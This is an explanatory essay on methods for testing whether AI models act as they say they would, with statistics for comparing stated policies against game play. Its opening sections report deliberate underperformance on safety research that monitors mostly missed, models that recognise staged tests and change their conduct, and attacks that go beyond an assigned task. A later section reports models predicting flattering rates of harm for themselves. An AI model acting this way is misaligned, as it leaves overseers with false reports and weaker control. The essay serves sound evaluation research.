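An attack is visible, but when a model does poor work on purpose, the result could equally be an honest failure. A written explanation won't help tell the two apart if the model makes up obstacles. OpenAI's staff saw GPT-6 Astra do this before they wrote *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

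OpenAI tested for this with matched coding tasks, describing the same kind of work as either safety research or research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Nobody could have established the difference from a single transcript, and the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

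This is direct response with a control group. It doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because the evaluator needs only the model's work. But it requires a large sample. If the items were independent, the evaluator would need about 490 under each description to detect a difference between 10% and 16% four times out of five. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number would be higher.

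The comparison alone also can't explain the difference. OpenAI found that the drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. The company says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

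Other models have refused openly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models as coding assistants in an AI lab and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part. A refusal is far easier to deal with than sabotage, because the lab knows it has to get the work done some other way.

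UK AISI has pointed out that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success, which the institute's tests might not catch. In game theory terms, such a model's policy specifies sabotage in a contingency that evaluators rarely manage to produce. They could instead ask the model whether it would sabotage the work if it were certain nobody would find out, but it would be unlikely to answer candidly.

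### Models predicting themselves

Models do have some knowledge of their own behaviour, although the evidence so far makes asking them look hopeless. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt. Typically, a model had to give the second character of its reply or say which of two options it would favour. The researchers knew the right answers because they had already run the prompts on the model.

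A model might predict its own behaviour correctly just from patterns in how language models usually reply. To rule this out, the researchers trained a second model on the first model's record of behaviour and had it make the same predictions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour. The model therefore seemed to draw on something about itself that the record did not contain.

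Still, the better predictor was wrong half the time, even after training for this purpose. The method also failed on longer outputs, such as stories. That makes sense if a model predicts itself by working out its reply and then reporting a feature of it. It can work out a one-word reply before answering a question, but not fifty turns of a task and all the responses it would get.

The advantage may disappear without special training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 open models' answers to questions about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

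Models seem to do better at describing general habits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. When asked about itself afterwards, the model described itself as inclined to take risks. They trained another model to write insecure code, and it acknowledged that its code was insecure. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give particular weights to the features of things like flats or holidays when choosing between them. The models could then report roughly what those weights were, and practice at reporting made them more accurate, including about other choices.

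These results are encouraging for an evaluator who wants to know a model's general tendencies, particularly if the model has no reason to hide them. But Betley and colleagues also studied backdoors, which make a model behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, though by default they couldn't output its trigger, which a complete policy would have to include. An evaluator could still treat a reported backdoor as a lead and search for the trigger by testing the model's behaviour.

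### When a model suspects a test

However carefully researchers stage a scenario, the model they are observing may suspect that it is staged. The model may then misbehave more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody real can get hurt, or less if it thinks somebody is testing its conduct.

The first problem was most severe with GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs in AISI's new scenarios, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. This makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, so the researchers left it out of the replays. Its attacks still went beyond the task it had been given, whether or not the targets were real.

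The second problem affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of its runs. Later Claude models said this much more often and attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

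Some arithmetic helps to judge how much suspicion could explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. If it suspects a test in a share a of its runs, its attack rate is

(1 − a) × 60%

If the model suspected a test in 35% of runs (a = 35%), the rate would be 39%. For the rate to fall to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, the model would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. So unless it suspected a test in nearly every run, something else must also have changed. Nobody knows the true value of a, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

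Anthropic has tried to measure models' unwritten suspicion that they are being tested by examining their internal activity during its own behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a transcript counts if the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The share of transcripts that counted was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audits used different situations from AISI's, so these shares don't settle the value of *a* either. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

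Varying the signs of a test while keeping everything else the same would show how suspicion affects a model's conduct more reliably than comparing runs in which the model did and didn't voice suspicion. That comparison would be a start, but the most blatant scenarios may both arouse suspicion and make the model less likely to act harmfully for other reasons.

Asking doesn't avoid this problem, because it is clear from a hypothetical question that nothing will happen as a result and that somebody wants to know the answer. Even asking about the test afterwards can affect the answer. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the exercise's purpose, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, but it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. Mythos 5 may have suspected a test more often than it wrote, or the question may have suggested the idea.

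Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. Their advice is supported by incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. A contingency depends on what the agent knows, so an agent faces the same contingency in a simulated network as in a real one that everyone has described as simulated. It will therefore do in the real network whatever it is willing to do in the simulated one.

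## Comparing a stated policy with play in one test

To test whether a model follows its stated policy, an evaluator needs two sets of answers from it about the same contingencies. In an ultimatum game, for example, a proposer might divide 100 points by offering the responder 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. If the model is the responder, its policy has eleven contingencies, one for each possible offer.

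### Running the test

1. List the contingencies, describing each one only by what the model will know when it chooses. Eleven offers make a complete list. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma has far too many histories, so there the evaluator draws a sample and fixes it before seeing any answers.
2. Ask for the policy, one question per new conversation: "If the proposer offers you 40 points, will you accept or reject?" The rules, the model's job and its settings should be the same as in play.
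3. Bring about the same contingencies in play: "The proposer has offered you 40 points. Do you accept or reject?" In longer games, this may take a scripted opponent.
4. Repeat each measurement, say 100 times per offer, and then run both methods a second time to find the noise floor.
5. Compare the stated and observed choices at each contingency, and only then average.

This comes to 1,100 conversations per run and 4,400 in all.

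In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) did the third step with a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points. Each of twelve open-weight models played twenty games per offer. The schedule was necessary because the same model played both roles, so its own proposals would otherwise have decided which offers it faced as a responder. Twenty games are enough to locate a sharp cutoff, but if a model accepts an offer half the time, the standard error of its acceptance rate is 11 percentage points.

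The stated policy and the observed play have to cover the same contingencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, then tried to predict those results by observing the same models in newly written scenarios of the same kind. The average correlation was only 0.14. If a model describes its conduct in one situation and then acts differently in a similar one, the mismatch may be due to differences between the situations.

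Settings matter too. Claude Sonnet 5 refused one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions with reasoning turned off and answered it with reasoning turned on.

### Measuring the gap

Let s_x(a) be the share of stated answers that choose option a in contingency x, and o_x(a) the share of observed choices. The total variation distance between them is

d(x) = ½ Σ_a |s_x(a) − o_x(a)|

The distance between the two sets of answers is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no option in common. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) describes it as the share of survey respondents who would have to change their answers to make two distributions match. Here, it is the share of the model's repeated answers that would have to change. If the model only ever accepts or rejects, the distance equals the difference between the two acceptance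 rates.

Models also refuse or give unusable replies, and dropping these can hide a gap between stated policy and play. Suppose a model's stated answers to an offer are 45% accept, 45% reject and 10% refusals to answer, while in play it accepts half the time and rejects the other half. The distance between the two is zero if the refusals are dropped, but 10% if they count as a third option. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) draws 64 responses at each decision point and counts all those without a recognisable action as a single category.

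The evaluator can average the distances over N contingencies in two ways:

plain gap = (1/N) Σ_x d(x)

weighted gap = Σ_x p(x) · d(x)

where p(x) is the reach probability. Take an invented example. The responder states that it rejects every offer below 50 and accepts the rest, but in play it always accepts 40 as well. The distance is 1 at an offer of 40 and 0 at the other ten, so the plain gap is 1/11, or about 9%. If proposers offer 40 in 30% of games, the weighted gap is 30%.

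The plain gap is the right measure of how well the stated policy describes the model across all the listed situations. The weighted gap matters more to someone who will rely on the policy in practice, because it shows that the policy will be wrong in three games out of ten. But the weighted gap also depends on what the proposers offer. If they offered 40 in only 2% of games, the same model's weighted gap would be 2%. The best approach is therefore to measure d(x) on a fixed schedule and take p(x) from the setting where the model will be used.

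An evaluator looking for rare harmful acts shouldn't rely on either average. If a model breaks its policy every time it reaches some contingency, but reaches it in one game in a thousand, those violations add only 0.1 percentage points to the weighted gap. The evaluator should also report the largest individual distances.

In games with several moves, reach probabilities can add up to more than 1 because one game can pass through several contingencies. The weighted sum is then the total gap per game, and dividing it by Σ p(x) gives the average gap per move.

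The distance also doesn't measure how much a departure from the stated policy changes the payoff. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which tests models' predictions of rock-paper-scissors players, reports errors in expected winnings alongside total variation. In the invented example, accepting 40 instead of rejecting it earns the responder an extra 0.3 × 40 = 12 points per game.

Averaging choices before comparing them with the stated policy can hide departures, because those in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in Fong and colleagues' trust game. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* matched people's conditional choices to the histories they met in later play and found no significant difference (p = 0.2362). The study used McNemar's test, which counts only people who switched and tests whether more switched one way than the other. If 15 people in 100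 had switched to cooperating and 15 to defecting, the test would have found no difference, although 30% had departed from their plans. A model that accepts offers of 40 more often than it stated and offers of 60 less often could also look consistent in a comparison of overall acceptance rates alone.

### How much of the gap is noise

Random variation biases these distances upwards, as it did the gaps that Gu and colleagues measured. If the model accepts with probability p under both methods, and the evaluator repeats each n times, the expected distance is roughly

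0.8 · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5, that is 12.6 percentage points with 20 repeats and 5.6 with 100. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. Averaging over more contingencies doesn't remove the problem.

Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, studies this bias in the earth mover's distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are. With only two options, one unit apart, it equals total variation. It may be the better measure for choices such as how much money to contribute, since total variation treats a stated 50 as equally different from an actual 45 and an actual 0. Hung warns that bootstrapping, which resamples the recorded answers, doesn't correct the bias, because the recorded answers are already too far apart.

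The second run of each method gives a direct estimate of the noise floor:

floor = ½ (gap between the two stated runs + gap between the two played runs)

excess = gap between stated and played − floor

All three gaps need the same contingencies, weights and number of repeats. If an evaluator saves money by splitting one run of 100 into halves of 50, the floor at p = 0.5 will be about 8 points instead of 5.6, and the evaluator will subtract too much.

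Subtracting even a correctly measured floor overcorrects when the gap is large. Suppose a model accepts an offer 50% of the time in its stated answers and 90% of the time in play. With 100 repeats, the measured gap averages about 40 points, which is correct, but subtracting a floor of 4.5 points leaves an excess of 35.5. The evaluator should therefore report the measured gap and the floor as well as the excess.

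Hung proposes a permutation test to check whether there is any gap between stated and played answers. For each offer, the evaluator mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the average gap. After a few thousand shuffles, an observed gap larger than 95% of the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance. The test assumes that answers are independent, but eleven answers from one sheet or ten moves from one game aren't, which is another reason to use separate conversations where possible.

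Noise varies so much between models that an evaluator can't apply one model's noise floor to another. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, ran every model three times in each condition before comparing results. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, two single runs need to differ by about 1.96σ√2 to count as different. The standard deviation ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another, so the required difference ranged from about half a point to almost seven. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, but the largest estimate was thirteen times the smallest.

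Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that if two models each answer a 164-question coding test once and both score about 50%, their totals must differ by 11 percentage points for an evaluator to distinguish them. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. A stated policy and play are easy to compare in the same way because both cover the same contingencies.

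If the questions are a sample, repeating them helps only up to a point. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, urge evaluators to make their statistical assumptions explicit. In *New Report*, a summary of their work, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population it represents. The eleven offers are the whole population, while forty histories from a repeated prisoner's dilemma are only a sample.

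Suppose the difference between stated and actual cooperation varies between histories with a standard deviation of 20 points, and cooperation is near 50%. With m histories and k repeats of each method per history, the standard error of the average difference is

√(0.2²/m + 0.5/(mk))

Spreading 4,000 plays over more histories gives a more precise average but less information about each history. The standard error of the average is 3.4 points with 40 histories repeated 100 times each, and 1.8 points with 200 histories repeated 20 times each.

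### Choices that create or remove a gap

The easiest way to create a gap between stated policy and play by accident is to ask for a minimum instead of a full table. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the responder to give the smallest acceptable amount as a whole number. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) prompts the model to accept or reject a specific offer. If an evaluator used the first prompt for the stated policy and the second for play, any difference could come from the form of the question, as it did with Blount and Bazerman's responders.

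A threshold also hides how consistently a model accepts an offer. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats each configuration 100 times and infers the threshold from play by taking the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. Accepting an offer of 40 in 51% of games therefore counts the same as always accepting it.

The answer format should match too. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with a list of options, answers changed significantly in 55% of their comparisons across four models and five game roles. Small changes in wording can also matter. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more generous in a dictator game when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". The study used ten neutral wordings of the task and repeated each ten times. Doing this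 for both methods would keep the effect of one odd phrase from being mistaken for a difference between the stated policy and the play.

If the policy questions and the game share a conversation, the model's earlier answers can push its choices toward or away from its stated policy, which can hide a gap between the two or create one. Armstrong isolated the internal trace that a first "yes" or "no" leaves in a model and artificially strengthened it. In three models before instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), this pushed the second answer the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions. In their tuned versions, it did so for 14% to 49%.

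Whether researchers ask for the policy before or after play matters only if the first task can affect the second, and using separate conversations prevents that. If practice seems important, as Selten thought it was for people, researchers can include the same sample games in both prompts.

The evaluator also needs to tell the model whether its answers are binding. If software will carry out the policy, the model makes no later choice to compare with it. The evaluator can still ask for a binding policy in some conversations and a non-binding one in others, then compare the answers. If the model states a cutoff of 50 when nothing depends on it and 40 when the software will enforce it, the non-binding answer did not accurately predict what the model would choose when its answer had consequences.

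Finally, the evaluator can show the model its stated policy during play. If its play then matches the policy, the model may have needed a reminder, or it may follow whatever policy appears in its prompt. Showing some copies of the model a policy with a different cutoff, also labelled as the model's own, would help distinguish these explanations. Shi and colleagues did something similar with assigned announcements.

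### Finding the cause

If the responder states that it would reject 40 and then accepts it, that one pair of answers shows very little. Over 100 repeats, the responder might say 45 times that it would accept the offer, and accept it 55 times when it plays. That 10-point difference is 1.4 standard errors, so random variation could easily explain it.

If a clear gap between the stated policy and play remains after repeated trials, the evaluator can change the policy question but not the game to check whether the model misread the question. If the model names 50 as its minimum but says it would accept 40 when asked about that amount, it probably misunderstood the word "minimum". Models can also misread the options. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although A was the option to defect. Asking what each player gets under each option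 would catch this mistake. It is safer to ask after the choice, or in a copy of the conversation, because the question may change what the model does.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information. Sobotka and colleagues decoded beliefs from models' internal activity and found that acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

To test for lost context, the evaluator restores whatever the software removed and changes nothing else. If a model breaks its rule about second defections when it sees only three rounds, but keeps it when it sees the whole game, the missing rounds were the cause. An agent may also lack any way to keep a promise. An old idea in the philosophy of language is that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what they promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this idea to agents whose abilities depend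 on how they are deployed. If an agent with no memory between sessions promises to remember something next week, it forgets because it has no way to remember, not because it changed its mind.

If the model understood the payoffs, could still read its plan, and departed from it far more often than noise would explain, the best remaining explanation is that it changed its mind. This assumes the model meant to follow the plan, which Shi and colleagues checked by asking for a private plan first. Asking for the policy again after play can show whether the model has revised its cutoff, say from 50 to 40, or still gives 50 and has either made an exception or can't follow its own rule.

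Bin Tareaf's study, which altered one factor at a time, gives some idea of how often such changes matter. Presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information or the set-up shifted it in 56 of 111. One change of presentation, swapping the order of two actions, still moved one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, showing a model its policy might help only when the record of the game is shortened. Testing all four combinations (policy shown or hidden, record full or shortened) would reveal this, but it would take twice as many runs as testing two.

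### What each method exposes and hides

Agreement between the methods also needs checking. If a model commits a harmful act 1% of the times it reaches a contingency, the answer "never" differs from its play by only one percentage point, but the model could have given that answer without knowing anything about itself.

As a control, Blandfort and Pawar asked each model both how often it would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their measured behaviour, and their predictions about agents in general matched that same behaviour just as well, at 0.28. When they saw only a description of the situation, the correlation for self-predictions was 0.04. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for agents in general,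 by 15 percentage points when they had only the description. A model may really behave better than most, but we can check this by comparing its play with that of other models, and if it plays no better than they do, its answer was flattering.

With either method, a model may also reproduce a familiar result instead of responding to the game. Bin Tareaf checked for this by giving the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer, so that a payoff-maximiser should reject anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its cutoff where the new payoffs required. If a model's stated and actual cutoffs both stay the same after such a change, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is following a policy it worked out for this game.

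| What the evaluator is looking for | Stated policy | Play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictions inside a policy | Exposes them if each question has its own conversation; on one sheet, the model can tidy them away | Hides those that involve contingencies the game doesn't reach |
| Conduct in rare situations | Gives a cheap answer for every situation on the list, which may be wrong | Hides it unless the evaluator can bring the situation about |
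| Failure to carry out a plan | Hides it, because the model doesn't have to act | Exposes the move, but only a stated plan shows that it was a failure |
| Answers tailored to the evaluator | Hides them, since a tailored answer can look sincere | Exposes them if the model takes the situation as real, and may hide them if it suspects a test |
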